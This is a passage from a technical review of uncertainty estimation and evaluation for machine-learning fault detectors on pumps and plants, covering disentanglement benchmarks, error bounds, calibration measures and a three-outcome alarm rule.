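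All of these methods work only if the features retain whatever makes a new input unusual. A classifier that separates overpressure from cavitation may rely on one band of vibration frequencies and discard the rest. If a cracked impeller shows up only in a discarded band, the cracked pump's features will look like those of a healthy pump, so the distance will be small.

To reduce this risk, some designs constrain the network during training so that different inputs stay apart in feature space. One such design, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), combines this kind of constraint with a final layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ and DDU as highly as deep ensembles for recognising unfamiliar inputs, though DUQ and DDU need only one pass. They base this on image benchmarks, such as telling photographs of house numbers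 from those of animals and vehicles, and warn that the results depend on the network's design and training.

A distance or density also has its own scale. It can rank inputs by familiarity, but it is not a variance in bar² or an amount of information in bits, so engineers cannot add it directly to the predicted noise to get a total.

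## Whether the two parts are really separate

Both splits produce two numbers that add up to the total, whatever the network has learned, but this does not guarantee that one number measures noise and the other measures ignorance. Researchers have tested whether they do, mostly on photographs and less often on tables of measurements and medical scans.

### What separation would require

If the two parts are separate, adding noise to the data should raise only the aleatoric score, and removing training data should raise only the epistemic score. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, turn this into four conditions. Each score must follow its own kind of uncertainty (two conditions), and neither may follow the other kind (two more). Evaluations often check only the first two. Using total uncertainty for both scores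 would pass that check, because it rises both when noise is added and when training data is removed.

The two scores can be correlated even when both are correct. For example, operators may seldom run a pump at very high load, and its pressure may also be noisier there, so both scores would rise together.

de Jong and colleagues therefore changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They retrained classifiers on seven amounts of data, from 1% to 100% of the original set. Separately, they shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the samples, which adds noise without changing the inputs. The loss of accuracy stood in for the uncertainty that each change had added. They then averaged the failures on the four conditions into a single error, with 0 for perfect separation. Reporting the total for both scores would give about 0.5, since it meets two conditions and fails the other two completely.

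### What the benchmarks found

The first large benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), compared nineteen uncertainty methods, nearly all of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the twelve methods that allow the entropy split, the rank correlation between the two scores ran from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means that both put the photographs in the same order. Some correlation was inevitable because ImageNet has fewer examples of the kinds of picture that are ambiguous. The team estimated the inevitable part at no more than 0.45 by comparing disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic scores. That estimate could be too low because it relies on the scores whose quality is in doubt.

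De Jong and colleagues ran their experiments on two image collections, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. The entropy split had an average error of 0.43 for deep ensembles, 0.46 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.36, the best result, for Flipout, a way of drawing random weights in a Bayesian network. An alternative split, in which the classifier predicts a noise variance for its raw class scores, averaged between 0.51 and 0.73, no better than not splitting at all. The ranking of methods is not very stable either. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro (2022) rated ensembles best and found that Flipout produced no epistemic uncertainty.

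Most of the error came from one score responding to changes that should have affected only the other. The aleatoric score usually rose as the training set grew, although the noise had not changed. A likely reason is that a network can memorise a small training set and then give confident answers. A detector trained on too few records might therefore underestimate the noise.

The epistemic score did better for a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, where its correlation with added label noise was only 0.015, but the aleatoric score's correlation with removed data was 0.947 in absolute value. When the team instead fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, both correlations were 0.9 or more in absolute value, and the epistemic scores were very small. Mucsányi and colleagues also started from pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may explain some of their high correlations.

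These experiments compare averages over whole datasets, and de Jong and colleagues warn that separating the two parts on average does not guarantee that they are separate for a single sample. The experiments also remove data at random, which leaves a few examples of every condition, so they do not test a load at which the pump has never run.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, checked the scores input by input on data with known answers. They took the inputs of 13 real tables and generated the outputs from random functions with known noise, so they could calculate how uncertain an ideal learner would be at each input. Across 17 regression methods, the rank correlation with the true values ran from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric scores and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic scores. The true noise and the ideal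 learner's uncertainty themselves had a correlation of 0.42, so each method should be judged by how far it exceeded that.

| Method | Correlation between its two scores | Excess over the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| SNGP with a noise output | 0.46 | +0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 |
| Boosted trees with an evidential output | 1.00 | +0.58 |

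By this measure the problem is milder than Mucsányi and colleagues reported, which is encouraging for residual detectors because they also use regression. But the truth in the table covers only the spread of functions that fit the data. If it also includes the error of the network's own prediction, the excess rises to +0.10 for deep ensembles and +0.24 for dropout, since disagreement does not reveal an error that all members share. A low correlation also does not make a score accurate, as the methods with the least entangled scores did not track the truth best.

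*Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026), which estimates people's ages from photographs, also found the scores easier to separate in regression than earlier work had found in classification. But its deep ensembles had low epistemic uncertainty even with little training data. The paper attributes this to the robustness that diverse members provide. A less favourable reading is that the score fails one of the four conditions because it barely responds to missing data.

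### Why the scores mix

Part of the problem is that both scores come from the same predictive distribution. With two classes, total entropy is at most 1 bit, so if the aleatoric part is 0.9 bits, the epistemic part cannot exceed 0.1 bits, however little the networks have learned about the input. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) avoids the shared source by training one part of a network on prediction errors for one score, and another part on lasting ambiguity in the labels for the other. This greatly reduced the correlation between the scores on five benchmarks. Label ambiguity is harder to measure for a pump, because vibration recordings rarely come with labels from several experts.

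Regression has no such cap, but its aleatoric score is still the output of a trained network, and Valdenegro-Toro found it unreliable on out-of-distribution inputs. In the housing experiment by Blørstad and colleagues, the ensemble's aleatoric score tripled under the shift, although the extreme houses may really have had noisier prices.

Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the network will have difficulty estimating the noise variance unless its inputs carry some information about the source of the noise. Suppose a valve near a pressure sensor vibrates 10% of the time, which raises the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.25 bar², and the network has no input related to the valve. Even on familiar data, the best it can do is predict the average variance, 0.034 bar², all the time, so the aleatoric score stays the same when the noise changes. An alarm threshold based on this average and meant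 to give 1% false alarms would be 0.475 bar. It would cause false alarms on about 34% of readings while the valve vibrates and almost none otherwise, or 3.4% overall.

Epistemic scores have a different weakness because ensemble members share training data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes the randomness of training from the variation that a different sample of training data would cause. An ordinary deep ensemble directly varies only the training randomness, so its members can all make the same mistake.

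Young shows how far disagreement can depend on the training procedure. When a suitably simple model fits every training point exactly, the ensemble's variance at a new input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $Px$ is the part of $x$ that lies in directions the training data do not cover. Training does not change the weights in those directions, so the starting noise survives there. Doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the reported ignorance. The formula does grow as an input moves into uncovered directions, so disagreement may still rank inputs sensibly when its size means little. Young also analyses the opposite case, in which training brings every network to the same answer. Disagreement then falls to zero even if the data cannot settle the question.

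*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that whether disagreement among ensemble members counts as epistemic depends on a modelling choice. It does if one imagines predicting with a randomly chosen member, but if the ensemble is treated as a single predictor, the usual reading counts all of its entropy as aleatoric.

### Epistemic scores in large networks

Epistemic scores tend to shrink as networks grow. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million weights. The larger networks were more accurate, so some decline in uncertainty was justified. But the epistemic share of total uncertainty also fell, to about 20% in the largest networks, and the aleatoric score was often better for detecting unfamiliar images.

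In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, much the same group (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) had tested 19 combinations of methods on medical scans. In every combination with a separate epistemic component, the average epistemic score was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, so the total was almost the same as the aleatoric score. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it did not help. Deep ensembles were less affected than dropout and performed best overall.

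*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests that a large network may act internally like an average of independent predictors, which would explain why separately trained copies agree closely. If each member of an ensemble averages $K$ independent predictors, the variance between members is only $1/K$ of the variance between the predictors. Averaging does not remove an error that the predictors share, so the copies can agree more closely than the network's accuracy warrants.

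The arithmetic of the entropy formula also limits how large the epistemic part can be. Suppose four of five networks are certain that a pump is normal, and the fifth gives cavitation a probability of 10%. The total uncertainty is 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 are aleatoric and 0.05 epistemic. All the doubt comes from one network, yet the formula counts most of it as noise. A proof for two classes by Christensen, Hannemose and their co-authors implies that no other set of five predictions with the same total has a larger epistemic part. Large networks tend to be very confident, so many of their predictions have totals this low. Adding networks to the ensemble raises the limit, and in the experiments it also raised the epistemic share.

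### The dispute over evidential networks

Critics doubt that an evidential network can learn from training how much evidence to output. Young cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not push a network to output a faithful measure of how uncertain its predicted probabilities are.

The two-class Dirichlet outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict a 50% chance of cavitation. If the loss depends only on the predicted probability, it is 1 bit for either output whatever the label, so the labels provide no basis for choosing between them. Some training methods instead average the loss over the Dirichlet distribution. The loss is then 1.44 bits for (1, 1) and 1.01 bits for (50, 50), so training favours larger parameters even when there are few recordings.

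In regression, the usual evidential design also links the two scores. The network outputs an amount of evidence $\nu$, and the epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$. If $\nu$ changes little from one input to the next, the two scores are almost proportional. This may be why the two scores had a correlation of 1.00 for the boosted trees in the table, whose output has the same form.

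*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) gives the main argument for such designs. Its training objective has an extra term that penalises evidence where predictions are wrong, which discourages large parameters. One test used a simple curve with the most noise in the middle of the training range. The penalty in that test used the error relative to the predicted noise, and the two scores were separate, as intended. However, that result concerns a region with plenty of data, and the penalty cannot be applied where there are no training points.

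Performance results give evidential methods mixed support. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, they were considerably better than other methods at distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones, but this advantage disappeared when the methods compared had similar accuracy. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found two evidential methods worse than an ordinary single network at choosing when to abstain, and among the worst at recognising unfamiliar images. The evidential network that Wizgall and colleagues tested was one of the two methods that tracked the truth least well. On this evidence, the scores may help to find errors, but there is little reason to read them as a measure of ignorance.

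### What an engineer loses

The total uncertainty does not depend on how a formula divides it, so it can remain useful when the split fails. Mucsányi and colleagues measured how well total scores separated correct from wrong predictions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary network. A total score can therefore rank samples for inspection, but the more elaborate methods did little to improve the ranking.

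Mohammadi and colleagues propose a rule that widens the alarm threshold when noise is high and abstains when model uncertainty is high. This rule does depend on separating the two. Suppose a sensor's noise variance is 0.04 bar², but at an unfamiliar load the variance output rises to 0.36 bar² while the ensemble members' predictions happen to agree. A threshold of 2.58 standard deviations then grows from 0.52 to 1.55 bar. Because the predictions agree, the detector does not abstain, and a fault that shifts the pressure by 1 bar causes no alarm. If noise were instead counted as model uncertainty, the detector would abstain on noisy readings that it could have judged.

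The two scores may overlap less if they come from different methods. Mucsányi and colleagues paired a Mahalanobis distance with the entropy of an ordinary network and found a correlation of only 0.15 between them. But a distance detects only some kinds of unfamiliarity. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether the epistemic scores could pick out red ones. Most methods did this well until the team matched the red and white wines by distance from the training data. The SNGP variant then scored 0.55, close to chance, and the deep ensemble did best with 0.67.

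Engineers can run versions of the two separation tests on their own detector before they adopt such a rule. They can retrain it without one range of loads and, separately, add artificial noise to the recorded pressures, then check which score changes in each test. If the aleatoric score rises at the missing loads, the alarm threshold will also widen when the pump runs at a load that was not in the training data.

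## Measures of the whole detector: error bounds, calibration and ranking quality

Engineers can run any detector on a test set and count its mistakes, whatever its uncertainty scores mean. The count estimates the true error rate only within a margin, because a detector that misses 1% of faults may well miss none in a small test set.

### What a count of misses supports

The standard way to calculate the margin is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which follows from the binomial distribution. Suppose a detector misses $k$ of $n$ independent faults. The upper bound $u$ on its miss rate is the rate at which $k$ or fewer misses would have a probability of only $\gamma$:

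$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = \gamma$$

Setting $\gamma = 0.05$ gives 95% confidence, in the sense that if engineers repeated the whole test many times, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. When the detector misses nothing, only the term $(1-u)^n$ remains, so

$$u = 1-\gamma^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad\text{at 95\% confidence,}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. No misses in 300 faults therefore support a miss rate below about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* applies the same formula to side effects in small medical trials. Ten patients without a side effect leave open a true rate as high as 26%.

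Stricter claims need proportionally more faults. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns false accusations by a detector of AI-written text, calculates that a bound below 0.1% requires 2,995 independent trials without an error. Misses also increase the number required, from 299 faults for a 1% claim with no misses to 473 with one and 628 with two. The engineer has to fix the number of trials in advance, because adding faults until the bound passes would let too many inadequate detectors pass.

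A good detector can still fail such a test. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, the chance of catching 299 faults in a row is $0.995^{299}$, or about 22%. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many examples are needed to test systems that abstain when unsure. If the true error rate on accepted outputs is 5%, 179 accepted examples give an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 10%. The number needed grows steeply as the true rate approaches 10%.

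### Why windows are not independent tests

Most detectors for vibration or process data classify short windows of a long recording, and the windows usually overlap. If each window has $L$ readings and a new one starts every $s$ readings, neighbouring windows share a fraction $(L-s)/L$ of their data. A few machines can yield thousands of test samples this way.

Suppose that ten pumps with worn seals provide 1,000 windows each, and that the detector either recognises the fault on a pump in every window or never does. A perfect score on 10,000 windows looks like a miss rate below 0.03%. It amounts to ten tests, which support only 26%. Real errors are less uniform. If each machine contributes $m$ windows and errors on the same machine have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ windows estimate the error rate about as precisely as

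$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the ten pumps, a correlation of 0.01 cuts the 10,000 windows to 910, and a correlation of 0.1 cuts them to 99.

Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured the effect of overlapping windows on recordings from phones and body-worn sensors, which classifiers use to recognise activities such as walking. Going from no overlap to 75% overlap gave nearly four times as many windows but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information for comparing two classifiers. They also simulated pairs of equally accurate classifiers. At 75% overlap, a standard test that should find a false difference 5% of the time found one 16.9% of the time.

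The error was far worse when the claim concerned people who were not in the data. Treating windows as independent produced a false difference in 72.4% of simulations, and correcting for correlation within each recording lowered this only to 66.2%. Using one value per person lowered it to 5.5%. For a claim about pumps of a certain type, the equivalent is to use one value per pump.

Counting windows can give a much smaller error bound than counting tests. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) built a detector for a rocket engine's electrically driven valves and tested it on 240 simulated valve movements, which they cut into 635,440 windows. Three quarters of the windows were faulty. If a detector missed none of them, counting windows would give an upper bound of about 0.0006% on the miss rate, while counting the roughly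 180 faulty movements would give 1.7%. Even the 1.7% bound would apply only to valves that behave like the simulated ones.

### Calibration error and its alternatives

For a detector that outputs probabilities, a test set also shows whether they match what happens. If the detector is calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) defines by sorting the $N$ samples into bins $B_k$ by confidence:

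$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_k)-\text{confidence}(B_k)\big|$$

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any one bin. This example has 1,000 verdicts in three bins.

| Confidence range | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
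| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.027, and the MCE is 0.10. Both depend on the choice of bins. If the engineer puts all 1,000 verdicts in one bin, the average confidence is 0.899 and the accuracy is 0.886, so the ECE falls to 0.013 although the detector is the same. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, call this dependence a major limitation, along with sensitivity to small test sets.

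Definitions of ECE also differ. Basora and colleagues compare the stated probability of a fault with the share of samples that are faulty, instead of confidence with accuracy. A useless detector can score perfectly on either definition. If 1% of samples are faulty and the detector gives every sample a 1% probability of a fault, its ECE is zero but it detects no faults.

Two other measures penalise such a detector for failing to tell faulty samples from healthy ones. With $y_i = 1$ for a faulty sample, $y_i = 0$ for a healthy one, and $p_i$ the stated probability of a fault, they are

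$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big], \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL), here in its version for classes, and the Brier score are both lowest on average when the stated probabilities equal the true ones, but they penalize confident misses differently. If the detector gives a real fault a probability of 1%, that sample adds 4.6 to the NLL sum and 0.98 to the Brier sum. At 0.01%, it adds 9.2 and just under 1. A few very confident misses can therefore increase the NLL without limit, whereas the Brier score barely distinguishes them from ordinary misses.

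For a residual detector, the corresponding measure is interval coverage, the share of measured values that fall inside the predicted intervals. On healthy data, the false alarm rate of a single residual is one minus its coverage. Mohammadi and colleagues set their thresholds at 2.576 predicted standard deviations, which should cover 99% of healthy readings. With abstention switched off, all of a system's residuals stayed within their thresholds on 98.8% of new healthy samples from a simulated pair of water tanks, 96.2% of those from a truck's exhaust treatment system and 99.5% of those from a petrol engine.

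Because an alarm from any residual counts, this joint coverage can fall below 99% even if every interval has its intended coverage. It cannot exceed the coverage of any single residual, so the engine's intervals were all wider than intended. Wide intervals make high coverage easy to reach but miss small faults, so a coverage figure means little without the interval widths.

### Temperature scaling

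Engineers can often reduce a calibration error without retraining. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw class scores $z$ by a constant $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature scaling uses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. For example, raw scores of 4 for "normal" and 0 for "faulty" give a 98.2% probability of "normal" at $T=1$ and 88.1% at $T=2$. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so a detector that reports the most probable class makes the same mistakes as before.

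One constant can correct only a general tendency toward over- or underconfidence. Basora and colleagues obtained better calibration for fault detection with isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve from score to probability. This method needs enough data to determine the curve.

Either correction depends on how common faults are in the held-out data. Basora and colleagues calibrated on data in which 75% of samples were faulty, while their final validation set had 15%. Suppose a stated fault probability of 50% is correct at the first share, and nothing changes except how common faults are. The odds of a fault then fall by a factor of

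$$\frac{0.15/0.85}{0.75/0.25} \approx 0.059,$$

and the correct probability is about 5.6%. On a real machine faults are rarer still. Oversampling faults during training causes the same distortion, which is why Basora and colleagues prefer to move the alarm threshold.

### Averages that hide a missed fault

All these measures average over samples, so a common condition can outweigh a rare one. A detector that has never learned to recognise a cracked impeller could still score well on 10,000 pump recordings if very few of them contain that fault.

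| Condition | Recordings | Verdict | Stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9,000 | Normal | 99.5% | 100% |
| Worn seal | 950 | Faulty | 99% | 100% |
| Cracked impeller | 50 | Normal | 99.5% | 0% |

The detector's accuracy is 99.5%. Calibration bins group recordings by confidence, so even with one bin for each stated confidence, the cracked impellers share a bin with the healthy pumps. In that bin 9,000 of 9,050 verdicts are correct, or 99.45%, close to the stated 99.5%. The ECE is about 0.0014 and the MCE only 0.01, yet the detector misses every cracked impeller while stating 99.5% confidence in its verdict. Narrower bins would not expose the problem, because the two groups have the same confidence.

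The remedy is to report the miss rate for each fault type, with its own bound. This takes more data, partly because more claims mean more chances for one of them to be wrong. A common correction divides the permitted probability of a wrong claim equally among the claims. For twenty fault types at a joint confidence of 95%, this gives $\gamma = 0.0025$ per claim. Showing that each miss rate is below 1% then takes 597 faults of each type without a miss, or 11,940 in total. The correction only about doubles the number needed per type, but few plants have hundreds of examples of a rare fault.

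Similarly, Priye and colleagues found that the number of accepted examples each group needed depended much more on how far its true error rate was from their 10% limit than on the number of groups. At a true error rate of 5%, having fifty groups raised the number each needed from 179 to 450. At 9%, each of the fifty groups needed 13,407.

### Calibration in a simulated chemical plant

*A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework* illustrates these problems. Its network diagnoses faults in the Tennessee Eastman Process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, and gives more weight to sensors that were stable and informative in training. The team reports 93.6% accuracy (94.3% in its comparison with other models) and better calibration than the same network achieves without the sensor weighting.

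| | Sensor weighting off | Sensor weighting on |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all 21,269 test samples | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| MCE, all test samples | 0.348 | 0.350 |
| ECE, 2,342 hard samples | 0.327 | 0.292 |
| MCE, 2,342 hard samples | 0.936 | 0.454 |

The team made the comparison network by switching off the sensor terms in the finished network at test time, rather than training a separate network without them. The other weights had adapted to those terms, so the comparison could make the weighting look more useful than it is. Both versions used temperature scaling with the same temperature.

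Over the whole test set, ECE improved by 0.0027 and the worst bin did not improve. The large improvement appears only on the hard samples, and the way the team chose them explains much of it. A sample counted as hard if the version without sensor weighting got it wrong or gave it a confidence below 0.80, so any hard sample with a confidence of at least 0.80 was one of that version's errors. Its accuracy on the hard samples is therefore zero in the upper confidence bins, and the gap there equals its average confidence. If the team applied the rule to the same probabilities that it later binned, an MCE near 0.9 was almost inevitable for that version.

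The hard samples were not selected by the errors of the version with sensor weighting. A second network of equal quality that made some different mistakes would also look better on these samples. Selecting them by a property of the data, such as the fault type, would give a fairer comparison.

Results by fault type are more informative. With sensor weighting, the ECE was 0.380 for fault 3, a change in the temperature of one feed, and 0.227 for fault 15, a sticking valve. For every other class it was at most 0.016. Only 40% of the samples that the network labelled as fault 3 were fault 3. The network almost never confused these two faults with normal operation, so its errors on them were mostly confusions with other faults. The team acknowledges that a single calibration temperature cannot correct errors specific to one class.

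Even the overall figures are probably optimistic. The team cut the simulated records into overlapping windows and shuffled them before separating training from test data, so near-copies of many test windows may have been in the training set. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), reducing the overlap by starting a window every 100 readings instead of every 2 lowered average precision by a median of 0.256 in matched runs with random splits, though some of the drop came from having fewer training windows. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) examines the same kind of leakage in bearing data.

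### Grading the sample-level scores

Calibration does not apply to scores that only rank samples, such as a distance in feature space. A common measure of ranking quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For error detection, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half.

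Suppose two wrong verdicts have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a wrong verdict with a correct one, and the wrong verdict has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is $5/6$, or 0.83. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the AUROC. A larger share of errors would not change it either, if their scores had the same distribution, so the AUROC does not measure how many errors remain after abstention.

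An engineer can answer that question with a curve of error against acceptance rate. The engineer accepts the verdicts with the lowest uncertainty and plots their error rate as the acceptance rate changes. For instance, 1,000 verdicts with 50 errors might give the following curve.

| Acceptance rate | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 20 | 2.2% |
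| 80% | 12 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 5 | 1.0% |

With a perfect uncertainty score, rejecting the most uncertain 5% of verdicts would remove every error. With a random score, the error rate would stay at about 5% however many verdicts were rejected. In this example, the first 100 rejections remove 30 errors, but the next 400 remove only 15 because the remaining errors have low uncertainty scores.

Fault detectors need a separate curve for missed faults, because the overall error rate can fall while the detector misses just as many faults. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 samples, 100 of which are faulty. It misses 20 faults and raises 200 false alarms, so its error rate is 2.2%. If the 500 most uncertain verdicts include all the false alarms and 60 correctly detected faults, but none of the misses, rejecting them lowers the error rate on the accepted samples to 0.21%. The same 20 faults still go unnoticed,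 and they are now half of the 40 faults among the accepted samples.

An uncertainty score belongs to one input, but its AUROC and error–acceptance curve are model-level measures of how well the score worked on one dataset. Both are estimates with a margin of error. With 20 errors among 1,000 independent verdicts, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05 by a common approximation. New operating conditions can change both the errors and how the score ranks them. Calibration can also change under new conditions, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that improving it for shifted images often made it worse for images like the training data.

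### Judging scores by the decisions they serve

A detector can look better on one measure and worse on another, which leaves open which measure should decide. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that the decisions should. With $c_F$ and $c_M$ again standing for the costs of a false alarm and a miss, the cheapest policy is to raise an alarm when the probability of a fault exceeds

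$$c = \frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alarm once the probability of a fault reaches 1%. How well it performs at probabilities between 40% and 60% then hardly matters.

Schneider and colleagues ask which values of $c$ are implicit in each measure. A measure passes their test if, for some weighting of $c$, ranking detectors by the measure always gives the same order as ranking them by average cost.

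| Measure | Weighting of $c$ that it implies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Only $c = 0.5$, where both errors cost the same |
| Brier score | All values of $c$ equally |
| NLL | Mostly values near 0 and 1, where one error costs almost nothing |
| ECE, MCE, error-detection scores, area under the error–acceptance curve | None |

The measures in the last row fail because they let other samples affect how much a verdict counts, although the actual cost of a verdict does not depend on them. In an ECE, an overconfident verdict and an underconfident one in the same bin can cancel out. The Brier score passes, but its weighting is poorly suited to fault detection. It puts half of its weight on cases where a false alarm costs more than a miss, and only 5% on cases where a miss costs at least 19 times as much as a false alarm.

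They propose instead choosing a plausible weighting of costs and averaging over it. They tested this on a wind farm operator who sells electricity a day ahead and bids only when the forecast is certain enough. They compared each measure's ranking of models with the ranking by money earned, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was −0.24 for ECE, −0.16 for NLL and 0.07 for error detection. Both of their own measures had a median of 0.16, with results ranging from about −0.16 to 0.4 across test sets. The case against the usual measures is therefore stronger than the evidence for the replacement.

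An engineer who knows what a miss and a false alarm cost can skip the weighting and calculate the total cost directly. Suppose that on 10,000 samples with 100 faults, detector A misses 10 faults and raises 20 false alarms, while detector B misses 2 and raises 300. A is more accurate (99.7% against 97.0%), but B costs less if a miss costs more than 35 times as much as a false alarm. A safety claim may instead set a separate limit on misses, and 100 faults are too few to rule out a true miss rate of 6% for B.

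## From score to alarm, silence or abstention

A detector that compares each reading with one threshold can either raise an alarm or stay silent. With an uncertainty score, it can also abstain and leave the reading to a person or a backup system. Mohammadi and colleagues built a rule with all three outcomes for their residual detectors and measured what each part contributed.

### A rule with three outcomes

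For each sample, an ensemble gives a mean prediction, a total variance $\sigma_*^2$ and the epistemic part of that variance, $U_{\text{epi}}$. The rule compares $U_{\text{epi}}$ with a limit $\epsilon$, and the residual $r$ with a threshold $J$.

| Epistemic part | Residual | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above $\epsilon$ | Any size | Out of range |
| At most $\epsilon$ | $\lvert r\rvert > J$ | Fault detected |
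| At most $\epsilon$ | $\lvert r\rvert \le J$ | No conclusion |

The adaptive threshold, $J = 2.576\,\sigma_*$, scales with the predicted spread and is set for a nominal false alarm rate of 1%. A rate of 0.1% would require a multiplier of 3.29. The team sets $\epsilon$ to the largest epistemic value in the training data after excluding the top 1%. Both settings therefore come from healthy data alone. About 1% of the training samples exceed $\epsilon$ by construction, so a pump with one reading a minute would produce about 14 out-of-range readings a day even when it is healthy and running under familiar conditions.

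A small residual leads to "no conclusion" rather than "healthy" because many faults do not affect a given residual. An out-of-range sample also rules out none of the team's candidate faults, but it triggers a warning to the operator.

In the earlier example, the five networks predicted 10 bar on average at both a familiar and an unfamiliar load. If the sensor reads 10.8 bar, the residual is 0.8 bar. At the familiar load the total variance is 0.06 bar², so the rule gives a threshold of 0.63 bar and the detector raises an alarm. At the unfamiliar load the variance is 2.04 bar² and the threshold is 3.68 bar, so the same residual causes no alarm. The threshold is higher there even before the epistemic limit is applied, because $\sigma_*$ already includes the disagreement among the networks.

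With a limit of, say, $\epsilon = 0.5$ bar², the reading at the unfamiliar load becomes "out of range", and the operator at least receives a warning. But a fault can go unreported when the epistemic part is just below the limit. If it is 0.49 bar² and the noise is 0.04 bar², the threshold is 1.88 bar, so a fault that shifts the pressure by 1.5 bar causes neither an alarm nor a warning. The detector would have caught the same fault easily at the familiar load.

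### What each part contributed

The team tested the rule on three systems: a simulated pair of water tanks, the part of a truck's exhaust treatment that doses urea, and the air path of a petrol engine on a test bench. They switched off the epistemic filter, the adaptive threshold, or both. Without the adaptive threshold, they used a fixed one that gave 1% false alarms on the training data.

Their main error rates differ from the usual ones. Each system has several residuals, and each residual should respond to some faults and not to others. A false alarm here means that a residual responded to the wrong fault, so the machine was still faulty. A miss means that a residual did not respond to a fault it should have detected. The table gives false alarms first and misses second, as percentages of samples averaged over residuals and faults.

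| Rule | Two tanks | Truck exhaust | Petrol engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, no filter | 14.1 / 21.1 | 13.8 / 51.1 | 4.8 / 54.3 |
| Adaptive threshold, no filter | 9.1 / 23.0 | 4.7 / 64.0 | 0.7 / 58.0 |
| Fixed threshold, epistemic filter | 2.8 / 43.2 | 8.7 / 66.1 | 2.1 / 65.4 |
| Adaptive threshold, epistemic filter | 2.2 / 43.8 | 4.0 / 72.9 | 0.4 / 67.3 |

On the two tanks, the full rule cut false alarms from 14.1% to 2.2% but raised misses from 21.1% to 43.8%. The filter accounted for almost all of both changes. On the truck and the engine, the adaptive threshold alone produced both fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the filter alone.

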